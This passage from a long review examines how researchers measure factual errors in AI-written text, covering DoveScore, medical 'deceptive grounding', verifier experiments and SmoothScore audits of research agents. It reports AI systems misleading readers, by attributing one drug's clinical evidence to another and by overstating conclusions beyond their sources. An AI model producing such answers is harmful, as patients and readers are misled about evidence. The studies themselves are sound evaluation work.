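Zheng and colleagues designed DoveScore, the last row of the table, to check the order of events as well as the facts. It divides the facts in a text into events and descriptions. Events happen at some point in a sequence, such as a resignation, while a description holds regardless of order, such as the number of hearts an octopus has. A language model checks each fact against the source. It then puts the accurate events into two lists, one in the order of the source and one in the order of the text. The order score is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the lists, and the formula is:

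*DoveScore = w × E × O + (1 − w) × D*

Here *w* is the share of the facts that are events, *E* is the share of events that are accurate, *O* is the order score and *D* is the share of descriptions that are accurate.

If a text has five events and five descriptions, all accurate, *w* is 0.5 and *E* and *D* are both 1. With the events in the right order, the text scores 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If eight of the ten pairs of events are reversed, *O* is 0.2 and the score drops to 0.6. If one pair is reversed, *O* is 0.9 and the score is 0.95.

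If the language model made no mistakes, every accurate text would score 1 and every reordered text would score less, for an AUC of 100%. The actual AUC is 65.25%, so the shortfall must come from the model's mistakes in carrying out the steps. If the model made one sorting mistake on the accurate text in the example, that text would also score 0.95, and the method could not distinguish it from a text with one reversed pair. This helps explain why DoveScore falls behind both whole-text judges at the hardest level.

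GPT-4o-mini performs every step of DoveScore and is also the best whole-text judge. In both roles it has to work out the order of events from a source of several thousand words. With the same model, DoveScore beats FActScore by almost 15 points, but it beats simply asking the model to judge the whole text by only 1 point. Most of the gain seems to come from considering the order at all, and little from the formula. Zheng and colleagues say the sorting step most needs further work.

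The formula also gives every pair of events the same weight, so reversing the violence and the outing lowers the score no more than reversing two unrelated events. Even with perfect sorting, an auditor who accepts every text scoring above 0.9 would accept the false story about Amy if the text were like the one in the example.

### Whether the reordered stories contain a false statement

One could object that not every statement in these stories is true, because putting the outing before the violence implies that they happened in that order, which they did not.

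The design of MontageLie supports this objection. The model that wrote the false texts had instructions to present each event as later than the ones mentioned before it. The test set also includes accurate summaries that the model retold in other ways, for example with flashbacks, and these count as correct even though their sentences are out of chronological order. The false texts are therefore wrong because they convey a false chronology to any ordinary reader.

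The objection is right about what the stories mean, but FActScore still misses the error. The false claim is not on the list of atomic facts, because splitting the text separates "Mike was violent" from "Amy went out with John" and discards the relation between them. If the list had included "Mike was violent after Amy went out with John", an ordinary check against the source could have rejected it. Splitting also hides the error about Dick Hanley. In the paragraph, the man who died in 1970 is the one born in 1936, which is false. The atomic fact "Dick Hanley died in 1970" is true because it no longer specifies which man it is about.

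So these errors are partly failures to extract the right claims, and better extraction could fix some of them. But twenty events form 190 pairs, and an auditor would have to decide which pairs matter. A reader may also draw conclusions that the text never states, such as that Amy provoked the violence. MontageLie does not measure that effect, because the annotators recorded whether the meaning had changed, not whether readers blamed the wrong person.

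A text can also mislead without getting any order or identity wrong. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), several language models discuss a news article, and some of its facts drop out along the way. Another language model then compares the remaining facts with the full list and judges whether they would give a reader a seriously wrong understanding of the event. The paper finds that it matters which facts are missing as well as how many. Losing a caveat or a piece of counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading, even if much of the content survives. Better extraction from the final text would not help, because the missing facts are not in it. The verdicts depend on the judging model's standard for what is seriously misleading.

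### Evidence about the wrong drug

Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that answers to health questions can be literally accurate and still mislead patients. Using a large set of queries about subjects such as disputed diagnoses and the safety of procedures, they found that retrieval-augmented systems tended to take facts out of context, omit important sources and reinforce patients' existing misconceptions.

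Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim studied one such error in detail for the medical AI company Lunit in *Deceptive Grounding* (2026). A user asks about one drug, and the system answers with clinical evidence about another as if it applied to the first. They call this deceptive grounding because the evidence is real and comes from a real document.

They tested 13 models on a benchmark that varies several conditions in combination to separate the effect of each. Under the most adverse conditions, between 8% and 87% of responses had the fault, depending on the model. Models with extra training on medical texts were not safer, and reached rates of up to 86.7%.

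In a further test, the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. The models then stopped attributing evidence to the wrong drug, but all the remaining failures were inventions. A model that has no good evidence on the drug in question seems to borrow evidence from another drug if it can, and otherwise to make something up. Removing the misleading documents would therefore replace one error with another, although a citation audit is more likely to catch an invention because no source supports it.

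The rates above come from conditions chosen to provoke the error. The researchers also tested a system already in use on 740 drug-disease pairs and found the error in 7.8% of cases. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, perhaps because less evidence has been published about them and the search returns more about their competitors. This result covers only one system, but it shows that the error occurs without an adversarial setup.

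A citation audit can catch or miss the error depending on how it extracts the claims. Suppose an answer about drug X contains the sentence "In a large trial, 40% of patients responded", with a citation to a trial of drug Y. The sentence is accurate on its own, so the citation passes. If the auditor first rewrites it as "40% of patients responded to drug X", the cited page no longer supports it. Gemini's mistake about the spinning cone column was easier to catch because the report had named the machine.

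Caruzzo and colleagues therefore add a check for whether the cited evidence is about the drug in the question. According to human judgments, 97.0% of the answers it flagged had the fault, and it flagged 98.7% of all the answers that did. They write that no existing framework includes such a check. That may be true of medical systems, but D-FActScore applies the same idea to biographies by requiring all facts about one person to come from that person's page.

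This check is easier than reviewing a long report. The question names one drug, so it is clear what the verifier should look for. A research report may discuss dozens of people, companies and products, and it may be unclear which of them a source describes. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student who is not on Wikipedia. A verifier would have to establish that a LinkedIn profile and a list of publications belong to the same person before using either to check the other.

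### Conclusions that these experiments do not test

Most of these texts are about a single subject, and for most of them the researchers sought out likely errors or created them. AmbigBio contains only ambiguous names, and the false texts in MontageLie were made to be false, so neither shows how often research reports contain such errors. MontageLie also compares each text with only one source, so it tests whether a judge can follow a long document, but not whether the judge can notice that two documents use different years or definitions.

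The experiments with FActScore also do not test conclusions that a report states outright, such as a rate, a comparison or a cause. Chiang and Lee give a deliberately absurd example of what their measure would miss, a sentence that explains Tokyo's population by the height of Mount Fuji. Both facts are true and each is about the right subject, so grouping them by subject would not reveal the error. Chiang and Lee leave this kind of error to future work and write that earlier studies had not evaluated it either. The false rate for the medical device is the same kind of error, because its two figures describe the same device and no events are out of order.

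## Experiments with verifiers that see all the evidence

In principle, a joint check can distinguish the true conclusion about Ruiz from the false one about Berg. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a two-step checker. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is another name for retrieval grounding.) A language model first compares a claim with each passage alone, then reads all the passages together and searches them again. The second step can overturn the first verdict in either direction.

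Several experiments test how well language models carry out joint checks in practice.

### A strict standard and a shortcut

Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, asked whether language models check the whole of a claim when they have all the evidence. They treat a claim as a set of parts and define a strict standard, known in logic as the closed-world assumption:

*accept a claim if, and only if, the evidence supports every part of it*

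Several pieces of evidence may jointly support a part. If the evidence doesn't settle a part, the verifier must reject the claim.

They also define a shortcut, which they call salient-constraint checking:

*accept a claim if one piece of evidence supports its most prominent part*

The most prominent part of a claim is usually its main statement, which a reader can look up in one place. In the claim "The device had 12 incidents in 2021, or 4 per million users", the main statement is the incident count. A verifier using the shortcut checks only that count, finds it on the agency's page, and accepts the claim. Under the strict standard, the verifier must also check the rate, and it rejects the claim because the maker's page gives no user count for 2021.

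Older test collections cannot show which procedure a model follows. Their false claims usually differ from the evidence in one prominent detail, such as a number, a name or the direction of a trend. If the claim had 15 incidents instead of 12, a model would reject it under either procedure.

### How the researchers built the false claims

Liu and colleagues therefore needed claims whose prominent part is true and whose error lies elsewhere. They started with true claims from three collections: NLI4CT (reports of breast cancer trials), SCITAB (tables from computer science papers) and SciVer (charts from computer science papers).

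For each true claim, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini built a three-layer graph. The bottom layer has five facts that a reader can find directly in the evidence. The middle layer has three relations, each combining at least two facts, and the top layer has three interpretations, each combining at least two relations. GPT-5-mini then changed one relation or interpretation but none of the facts, and wrote a false claim based on the change.

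In one example, a chart shows a model scoring about 0.37 and a baseline scoring about 0.22 at the same noise level. The false claim is that the model keeps a similar advantage across most noise levels. The two scores are right, but a verifier has to compare the curves across the whole chart to test the claim.

One of the researchers checked all 685 generated claims and kept 583, discarding the rest mostly because they were ambiguous. Even so, not all the printed examples fit the design. One false claim is that a trial admits women "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background", when according to the report only Japanese women are eligible. A single line in the report refutes this claim, although GPT-5-mini's instructions ruled out claims that could be refuted that way.

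In another example, an interpretation of a table was changed to say that models with a component called TVmax are the most accurate in every attention setting. A TVmax model is the most accurate in two of the table's three settings, and the third has no TVmax model, so the table neither proves nor contradicts the statement. Some errors in the experiment may therefore have causes other than a failure to combine facts.

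### Results for eight commercial models

The table gives the percentage of false claims that each model rejected. In each pair, the left number is for the ordinary false claims and the right is for the new ones.

| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 → 88.7 | 93.0 → 91.0 | 92.5 → 87.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.1 → 84.7 | 92.0 → 82.5 | 84.5 → 73.4 |
| o4-mini | 91.1 → 76.8 | 88.0 → 77.0 | 87.8 → 63.4 |
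| GPT-4o-mini | 85.1 → 73.4 | 81.0 → 67.0 | 59.2 → 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 → 73.9 | 89.0 → 74.0 | 87.3 → 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 → 82.3 | 91.5 → 83.5 | 90.6 → 76.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 → 86.2 | 92.5 → 89.5 | 94.8 → 83.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1 → 84.7 | 90.5 → 87.5 | 91.1 → 85.9 |

Every model did worse on the new claims in all three collections. GPT-5.4 dropped by only 2.0 to 5.4 points, while Gemini 3.0 Flash dropped by 12.7 to 26.7.

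With about 200 claims per group, chance could explain the smallest drops. Liu and colleagues put the sampling error at 3 points, and the drops on tables for GPT-5.4 and both Claude models fall within it. The usual 95% margin for a difference between two such percentages is wider, at about 5 to 6 points, and all three of GPT-5.4's drops fall within or just outside that margin. There is therefore little evidence of a weakness in GPT-5.4, but the evidence is much stronger for the models as a whole, since 11 of the 24 drops exceed 10 points.

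The new claims also tend to be longer, but length does not seem to explain the drops. When the researchers rewrote 50 ordinary false claims from each collection in a longer, more formal style, the models rejected them about as often as before. All eight models are older than the leading systems of autumn 2026, which may do better.

### Giving the verifier parts of the answer

A verifier may accept a false combination because it missed a fact or because it found the facts but did not relate them correctly. To separate these causes, Liu and colleagues gave the models the original evidence with different amounts of help from the graph.

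Giving the models the five facts did not consistently improve their performance. Compared with having no help, they rejected about as many of the new false claims on trials, slightly more on tables and fewer on charts. Adding the relations between the facts improved performance in all three collections. When the interpretations were added as well, the models came close to a perfect score on trials and tables, but on charts they only returned to their level without help.

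This suggests that finding the facts is not the main difficulty, at least when the evidence is a single report or table. The good results with the full graph are less informative, because the graph contains the correct conclusion and the model only has to notice that the claim differs from it. The relations can also reveal the answer. In the trial example, one of them states that only Japanese women are eligible, and GPT-5-mini changed that same relation to make the false claim. A citation chain would help a verifier in a similar way, provided the chain's author had worked out the relations correctly.

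### Why stricter instructions did not help

Liu and colleagues also varied the instructions they gave Gemini 3.0 Flash. In the lenient versions, they told it not to reject a claim merely because evidence was missing. In the strictest version, they turned the strict standard into a procedure, telling the model to split the claim into minimal parts and reject the whole claim if any part lacked full support.

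Under stricter instructions, Gemini rejected more of the new false claims but also more true ones. The instructions made it demand more before accepting any claim, rather than making it better at telling false claims from true ones. Even under the strictest instructions, it rejected fewer of the new false claims than of the ordinary false claims. Splitting a claim into parts still leaves a part such as "across most noise levels", which the verifier can only test by combining facts.

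The same trade-off explains some of the differences between models. On charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 83.1% of the new false claims, compared with 60.6% for Gemini 3.0 Flash, but it accepted only 52.6% of the true claims, compared with Gemini's 75.6%. On an equal mix of true and new false claims, each model would be right about 68% of the time.

From this pair and the effects of the instructions, Liu and colleagues conclude that model families differ in how much support they require, not in how well they reason, but their results do not fully support this. On charts, GPT-5-mini accepted more true claims than Gemini 3.0 Flash (78.4%) and also rejected more of the new false ones (73.4%), so it was better at distinguishing true claims from false ones. GPT-5-mini had written the false claims itself, but in a small test where Gemini reworded them, it did not do consistently better on its own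 wording.

Training a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of this kind made it more inclined to reject claims in general but did not improve its reasoning about combinations of sources.

### One document or several

In these experiments, the evidence for each claim came from a single document, so the verifier never had to compare two sources. Liu and colleagues left out the NLI4CT claims that compare two trials, and each table or chart was presented on its own.

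Other work suggests that several sources make the task harder. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built a test from 1,913 claims in AI answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. The six models they tested scored lower when the relevant content was in a longer source or spread over several.

*DuSE-Bench* (2026) tests questions that a system must answer from a conversation, from documents or from both. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 73.3% of the questions that needed only the conversation and 65.9% of those that needed both sources. These results don't separate the difficulty of combining the evidence from the difficulty of finding it.

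### When part of the evidence is missing

A good verifier should also notice when the evidence lacks something the claim needs, such as the medical device's user count for 2021. *INTEGROUND* (Jiayang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,625 true claims that each need several pieces of evidence. The claims came from four existing collections. EntailmentBank covers school science, WiCE has Wikipedia claims with their sources, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue have questions and answers that the researchers turned into statements.

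A model received all the needed evidence, all of it plus irrelevant material, only part of it, or a set that was missing needed evidence and included irrelevant material. It had to classify the claim as entailed by that evidence or not. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for two models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Collection | GPT-4o, complete | GPT-4o, partial | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complete | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, partial |
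|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 97.4 | 34.4 | 85.3 | 67.9 |
| WiCE | 68.4 | 85.3 | 44.2 | 97.2 |
| HotpotQA | 82.2 | 74.8 | 67.0 | 95.0 |
| MuSiQue | 48.0 | 84.2 | 31.4 | 98.4 |

On EntailmentBank, GPT-4o wrongly accepted about two thirds of the claims that had only partial evidence. Jiayang and colleagues attribute this to models filling the gaps from memory. For example, the claim that the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer needs three premises: the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of Earth, a hemisphere of Earth is a place, and a place has the most sunlight in summer. Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet classified the claim as entailed when given only the first premise.

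All the claims in this experiment are true, so these models misjudged the evidence but still accepted true claims. In a check on the device report, a verifier that made the same mistake by assuming the device had about 3 million users in 2021 would accept the false rate. The experiment does not show how often verifiers accept false claims this way.

Some of the errors may also be reasonable judgments. If the evidence about sunlight lacked only the premise that a hemisphere is a place, most people would accept the claim anyway, but the test would count that as a mistake. EntailmentBank contains many such obvious premises, which may partly explain why the models did so badly on it.

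The opposite error was also common. When given the complete evidence, GPT-4o rejected more than half of the MuSiQue claims, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected more than two thirds. Here again, the labels are not always right. One claim labeled as supported is that Honda, Toyota and Nissan opened US assembly plants in 1981. The passage says that they opened the plants a decade after the 1973 oil crisis, "affected by the 1981 voluntary export restraints". The claim wrongly combines the plant openings with the year of the restraints, so a careful verifier should reject it.

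Jiayang and colleagues then gave the language models the verdict of a smaller, typically stricter classifier trained to judge entailment. The models got better at spotting missing evidence but also rejected more claims with complete evidence, the same tradeoff as with Gemini's instructions. The models in this experiment date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

A joint check that uses only the sources an answer cites will probably often lack some of the evidence it needs. In *DuSE-Bench*, four models left part of the needed evidence uncited in 82% to 89% of their correct answers. A verifier given only the cited passages would have to reject many of these answers or fill the gaps itself.

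Adding irrelevant evidence made little difference in the tests by Jiayang and colleagues, but a passage that repeats earlier evidence may look like confirmation, as when two pages report the same survey. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tests this in medicine by having a language model judge a claim from some passages, then judge it again after another is added. Models gave too much credit to further evidence from the same trial, and recognizing the shared origin was not enough to prevent this.

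### Wrong answers from the right evidence

A model that writes an answer also has to combine evidence, and question-answering experiments show how often models fail to do this when the evidence is available. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,186 chemistry questions. Each question takes one to four steps, or hops, each requiring a separate fact. For example, a system might have to identify a compound from one document and then look up its properties in another.

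The models answered 37% of the questions correctly on average from memory alone, and 69% when given exactly the paragraphs needed for each question. These paragraphs are about 190 tokens each, so the models had little text to search through. They reached 81% when they searched for evidence in up to five rounds and wrote a partial answer along the way.

The researchers then checked the wrong answers from this last setting for composition failures, in which the correct entity or claim was in the retrieved text but the final answer named the wrong entity, was too vague to name the right one, or merged several into one. On average across the eleven models, 87.3% of wrong answers were composition failures. Among cases in which the system had retrieved evidence for every hop, the figure was 58.6%.

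The 87.3% is a share of wrong answers, not all answers. For GPT-5, 163 of 227 wrong answers were composition failures, or about 14% of the 1,186 questions. For Mistral Large, 280 of 293 were, or about 24% of the questions. Besides wrong combinations of facts, composition failures include vague answers and cases where the right name appeared in the text but the system had not retrieved everything needed to recognize it as the answer.

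Part of the difficulty seems to come from answering without intermediate steps. Given the needed paragraphs, GPT-4o answered 56.3% of the questions correctly when it gave only a short answer, and 78.1% when it was told to reason step by step first. Liu and colleagues tried splitting up a finished claim, whereas here the model worked forward from the evidence. Step-by-step reasoning might also help a verifier, but this experiment did not test verification.

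### Knowing the dates but not the order

*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in models that answer from memory. Its main experiment supplies no documents, so it tests how models combine what they already know, not how they use retrieved sources.

The questions were about the order of historical events, such as the invention of the telephone and the moon landing. A question counted only if the model gave the right facts consistently when asked in different words and answered each sub-question correctly on its own, so an error on the full question could not simply be due to not knowing a date.

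Three small open models were about equally accurate on the individual facts but differed greatly in combining them. On questions about two events, Qwen3-8B failed on none of 17, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3 of 25, and DeepHermes-3 on 9 of 19. Longer questions were much harder, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed on 37 of 53 questions about roughly four events.

These numbers somewhat overstate the problem. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 failures and found that 70 were due to scoring or formatting. When they let Qwen3-8B think at length before answering, it corrected 23 of 32 earlier failures on questions with four or more events.

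A smaller test gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct all the facts in the prompt, which makes it closer to retrieval. The questions were about family relations, positions and numbers in invented settings. The model answered every sub-question correctly in 36 cases, and the paper reports that it still got the full question wrong in 88.9% of these. However, the results for the separate question types add up to 28 failures, or 78%. Both figures are high, but they come from one small model and few cases.

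### What a joint check would do to a report

Liu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how a joint check would change a report. Suppose a report has 100 conclusions that combine sources, and 10 of them are false in the same way as the new claims in that study.

If the verifier did as well as GPT-5.4 did on tables, it would pass about 68 true conclusions and 1 false one, and reject 22 true ones and 9 false ones. False conclusions would fall from 10% of the conclusions in the original report to about 1% of those that passed. If the verifier did only as well as Gemini 3.0 Flash did on charts, it would also pass about 68 true conclusions, but it would pass 4 false ones, and about 5% of the conclusions that passed would be false.

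A joint check can therefore remove many false conclusions. Results could be worse than this estimate when the evidence comes from several web pages, or better with a newer model. The false conclusions that pass will probably be those that apply accurate figures too broadly, or those whose missing premise seems plausible.

Deleting everything the verifier rejected would remove 22 true conclusions in both versions of the example, along with 6 false ones in one version and 9 in the other. It would be better to recheck the sources after a rejection, although statements that are all true can also mislead a second reviewer.

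## Measurements of research systems in use

In the experiments so far, researchers selected or wrote most of the claims for a test. Audits of working research systems instead start from the reports those systems produce. Most of these audits score citations, but a study from October 2026 scores conclusions.

### Working links and unsupported sentences

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models with web search on 130 research questions. A program splits each report into sentences and pairs each sentence with its citations. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program also assigns it to the uncited sentences before it. Each pair gets three yes-or-no verdicts on whether the link opens, whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence, and whether the page supports the sentence's facts. The last verdict is "no" if the page contradicts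 the facts, omits them or leaves them uncertain.

For the 11 commercial models, 94% to 100% of links opened and 81% to 96% of the pages were on topic, but the cited page supported the sentence in only 39% to 77% of cases. The paper calls this last figure factual accuracy, but it measures only agreement with the cited page, so a true sentence fails if it has the wrong link, and a false one passes if it accurately repeats an unreliable page.

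Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. When they raised the limit from 2 to 150, the share of supported pairs fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper reports an average fall of about 42%, which is the mean of 62 and 22 percentage points and describes neither model well. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came as the limit rose from 2 to 10.

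The paper attributes the fall to information overload, meaning that a model reports facts less accurately as the number of sources grows. The scoring rule may also contribute. With more sources, a model may write more sentences that draw on several of them, and such a sentence fails when checked against each page separately, even if the pages together support it. The paper doesn't separate these causes. It also doesn't give the number of citations for each search limit, so the sampling error is unknown.

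The same rule determines which combination errors the audit can detect. If the report on the medical device cites both pages for its false rate of 4 per million, the rate forms two pairs and both should fail, but both pairs for the correct rate of 20 per million should fail too. If the rate has no citation of its own, the audit uses the citation from a later sentence in the same passage, or skips the rate if there is none. The false biography of Dick Hanley would pass if it cited the right page for each year.

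### Matching every statement with every source

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues audited public AI search engines and deep research agents through their websites in August 2025. They asked 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 questions from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

For each answer they build two matrices, with a row for every statement and a column for every source the system lists. In the citation matrix, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the support matrix, a language model enters 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. Two of the eight measures compare the matrices:

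*citation accuracy = cells that are 1 in both matrices ÷ cells that are 1 in the citation matrix*

*citation thoroughness = cells that are 1 in both matrices ÷ cells that are 1 in the support matrix*

In the paper's example, an answer has seven citations, four of them accurate, and the support matrix has ten 1s. The answer's citation accuracy is therefore 4/7, and its thoroughness is 4/10.

Three measures concern the sources: the share of listed sources that the answer never cites, the share it needs to support its statements, and the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports. The other three concern the text: how much of it is relevant, whether an answer to a debate question gives only one side, and whether a one-sided answer is also stated with the highest confidence.

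The device report would have three rows, one for each statement, and two columns, one for each source. The agency's page supports the incident count, the maker's page supports the user count, and the row for the rate is empty. The method therefore counts one statement in three as unsupported, even if the rate has no citation, which is an improvement on audits that find claims only through their citations. But the row would also be empty for the correct rate of 20, so the method doesn't distinguish a correct rate from a wrong one.

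Citation accuracy, by contrast, is 2/2 if the false rate has no citation and 2/4 if both pages are cited for it, so omitting the citations gives a better score, as it does under the scoring by Zhu and colleagues.

The measure of one-sidedness can detect an omission, since an answer that leaves out all the opposing evidence counts as one-sided. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 55% of the debate questions, and Microsoft Copilot's Think Deeper mode to 95%. An answer with a single opposing statement passes, so the measure doesn't show whether the answer weighed the two sides properly.

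The share of unsupported statements ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. These figures count inventions, faulty combinations and sound inferences from several pages together. Perplexity's figure is hard to reconcile with its reported citation accuracy of 58%, because few of its citations should be accurate if almost none of its relevant statements had support from any listed source. For Gemini, the paper gives a citation accuracy of 50.3% in a table and 40.3% in the text. In a check of 100 support verdicts, the judging model's verdicts correlated with human ones at 0.62, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement.

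### How SmoothScore grades a conclusion

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) looks for an error it calls smoothing. A smoothed conclusion draws on several pieces of evidence and has some support, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies.

In one example, a report names three techniques for making large AI models faster: dropping redundant input, using only part of the network for each input, and stopping the computation early. It concludes that using all three "ensures" that models can grow enormously without a matching increase in delay. The sources show that each technique saves computation in some settings. The conclusion relies on the bridging assumption that these savings accumulate, but none of the sources tests all three together, and each technique can introduce delays.

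The scoring method, SmoothScore, has five steps:

1. A language model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight. It keeps each one whole, with its hedges and conditions, instead of splitting it into atomic facts.
2. For each conclusion, two agents search every document that the report cites anywhere. One collects quotations that support the conclusion, and the other collects quotations that contradict it, limit it or show a rival approach succeeding.
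3. A model lists the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss, such as cost or accuracy, and merges duplicates.
4. It assigns each quotation to an aspect, so that evidence for and against the same point appears together.
5. GPT-5 reads the conclusion with the grouped evidence and gives it a score from 1 to 5.

The score reflects how much someone would have to change the conclusion to make it faithful to the evidence:

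| Score | Smallest sufficient change |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change an important part, such as the scope or the degree of certainty |
| 4 | Narrow the whole conclusion substantially, or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The judge has instructions not to count quotations. One report predicted that reinforcement learning with checkable answers would become a mainstream part of training reasoning models. The agents found 61 supporting quotations and 77 opposing ones, but the conclusion scored 2. Most of the objections showed that the method has limits or rivals, and the report hadn't predicted that it would work everywhere or replace the alternatives.

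This design could distinguish between the two device rates. The judge would receive an incident count from 2021 and a user count from 2025, and should detect that no document connects them. If the sources include the right user count, the rate of 20 should score 1, because the judge may accept reasonable inferences across findings. This works only if the first step selects the rate as a main conclusion and the quotations include their dates.

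The judge treats the cited documents as the only evidence, so a conclusion can score 1 even if the report left out a study that would overturn it.

### Results for seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues took 125 questions from four benchmarks: ResearcherBench, ScholarQA-CS2, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. They used these questions to test four general models with web search (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5), Google's Gemini Deep Research, and two open research agents, QUEST and DR Tulu. The systems' reports contained about 5,700 conclusions. Each range in the table gives the lowest and highest results across the four benchmarks.

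| System | Conclusions scored 3 or more | Conclusions scored 4 or more | Documents per report | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% | 9–15 | 9–19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% | 10–20 | 16–30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% | 19–31 | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 19–32 | 1–4% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% | 9–11 | 29–74% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% | 14–18 | under 1% |
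| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% | 31–49 | unknown |

On every benchmark, at least 22% of each system's conclusions scored 3 or more. The rate of serious distortions, scored 4 or more, varied far more between systems. It was lowest for the two OpenAI models, at 1% to 4% of conclusions, and highest for Gemini Deep Research, at 22% to 35%.

Systems that cited more documents tended to have worse scores, with a rank correlation of 0.37. But when Singha Roy and colleagues compared reports by the same system on the same benchmark, the correlation was only 0.03. So the number of sources may have little effect in itself, and the systems that cite many may differ in other ways. The steep fall that Onweller and colleagues found is compatible with this, because they scored citations instead of conclusions and deliberately changed the search limit.

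Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited on ResearcherBench, and none in 45 of its 65 reports there. It opened an even smaller share on the other benchmarks. It worked mostly from search snippets, which had a median length of 585 characters and can easily omit a condition that the full page states.

The share of pages opened does not explain the ranking, though. QUEST opened far more of its cited pages than Luna and still smoothed more. Like the agent that Zhu and colleagues describe, it receives only extracts chosen to fit its stated goal, which may filter out contrary evidence. The low figures for the Claude models are also uncertain. Their search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers could count the pages the models fetched in full but not measure how much text the search itself returned.

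### Giving the systems the full documents

Singha Roy and colleagues then had Luna and Sonnet 5 write new reports on 61 of the ResearcherBench questions. In one version, the model could not search but received the full text of the documents its earlier report had cited. In another, it searched as before, with added instructions to state the conditions of each result, report disagreements, avoid conclusive language, and not combine separate findings into a stronger conclusion than the sources establish. In a third, it had both the documents and the instructions. The table gives the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

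| Version | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Giving the models both documents and instructions removed more than half of the smoothed conclusions for each model. A model can't state a condition it wasn't given, and it may omit a condition that is in the documents unless it is instructed to include it.

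The instructions also describe almost exactly what the judge penalizes, so some of the improvement may come from more cautious wording that suits the scoring rule. The paper's examples suggest that at least part of the improvement is useful. On a question about training medical AI on data from several hospitals, Luna's web search report called a combination of privacy techniques, governance and clinical validation "the most credible approach", which scored 3. With the documents and instructions, Luna recommended the same combination but added that the documents don't show that it completely removes the technical or legal barriers, which scored 1. The new reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, and the study did not test whether readers reached better conclusions from them.

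### How far the judge agrees with people

To check the judge, two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. Their scores were identical for 58% of the conclusions. The judge's scores were identical to those of one researcher, Annotator 1, for 56% and within one point for 93%.

Agreement is weaker on which conclusions are seriously smoothed. Annotator 1 gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge scored 3 or more. A high score for a single conclusion is therefore a reason to recheck it, not proof that it is wrong.

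The judge's scores also differed more between systems than Annotator 1's did. On these 73 conclusions, the judge's averages were 1.71 for Luna and 3.04 for Gemini Deep Research, and the annotator's were 1.96 and 2.71. Two other language models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave higher scores overall, with averages of 3.83 and 4.42 for Gemini Deep Research. Both still ranked Luna best, DR Tulu next and Gemini Deep Research worst. This makes it less likely that Luna led Gemini Deep Research only because an OpenAI judge favoured an OpenAI model. The order of these three systems is therefore better established than the percentage of smoothed conclusions for any of them.

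A separate test supports the search for evidence, but not the scores. Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their reports using the quotations that the two agents had collected, and GPT-5 graded the results against criteria written by experts. Luna's grade rose by 4.4 points and Sonnet 5's by 12.0, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 when they revised without new material. Revising with the complete cited documents raised the grades less, by 4.1 and 9.7 points, even though the documents were five to ten times as long as the quotations.

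Singha Roy and colleagues argue that older fact-checking scores would miss smoothing, because a claim can leave out a limitation even when every cited document supports it. The argument is sound, but they did not run FActScore or a citation audit on the same reports, so their results don't show how many of the smoothed conclusions would have passed either check.

### Which questions and which errors

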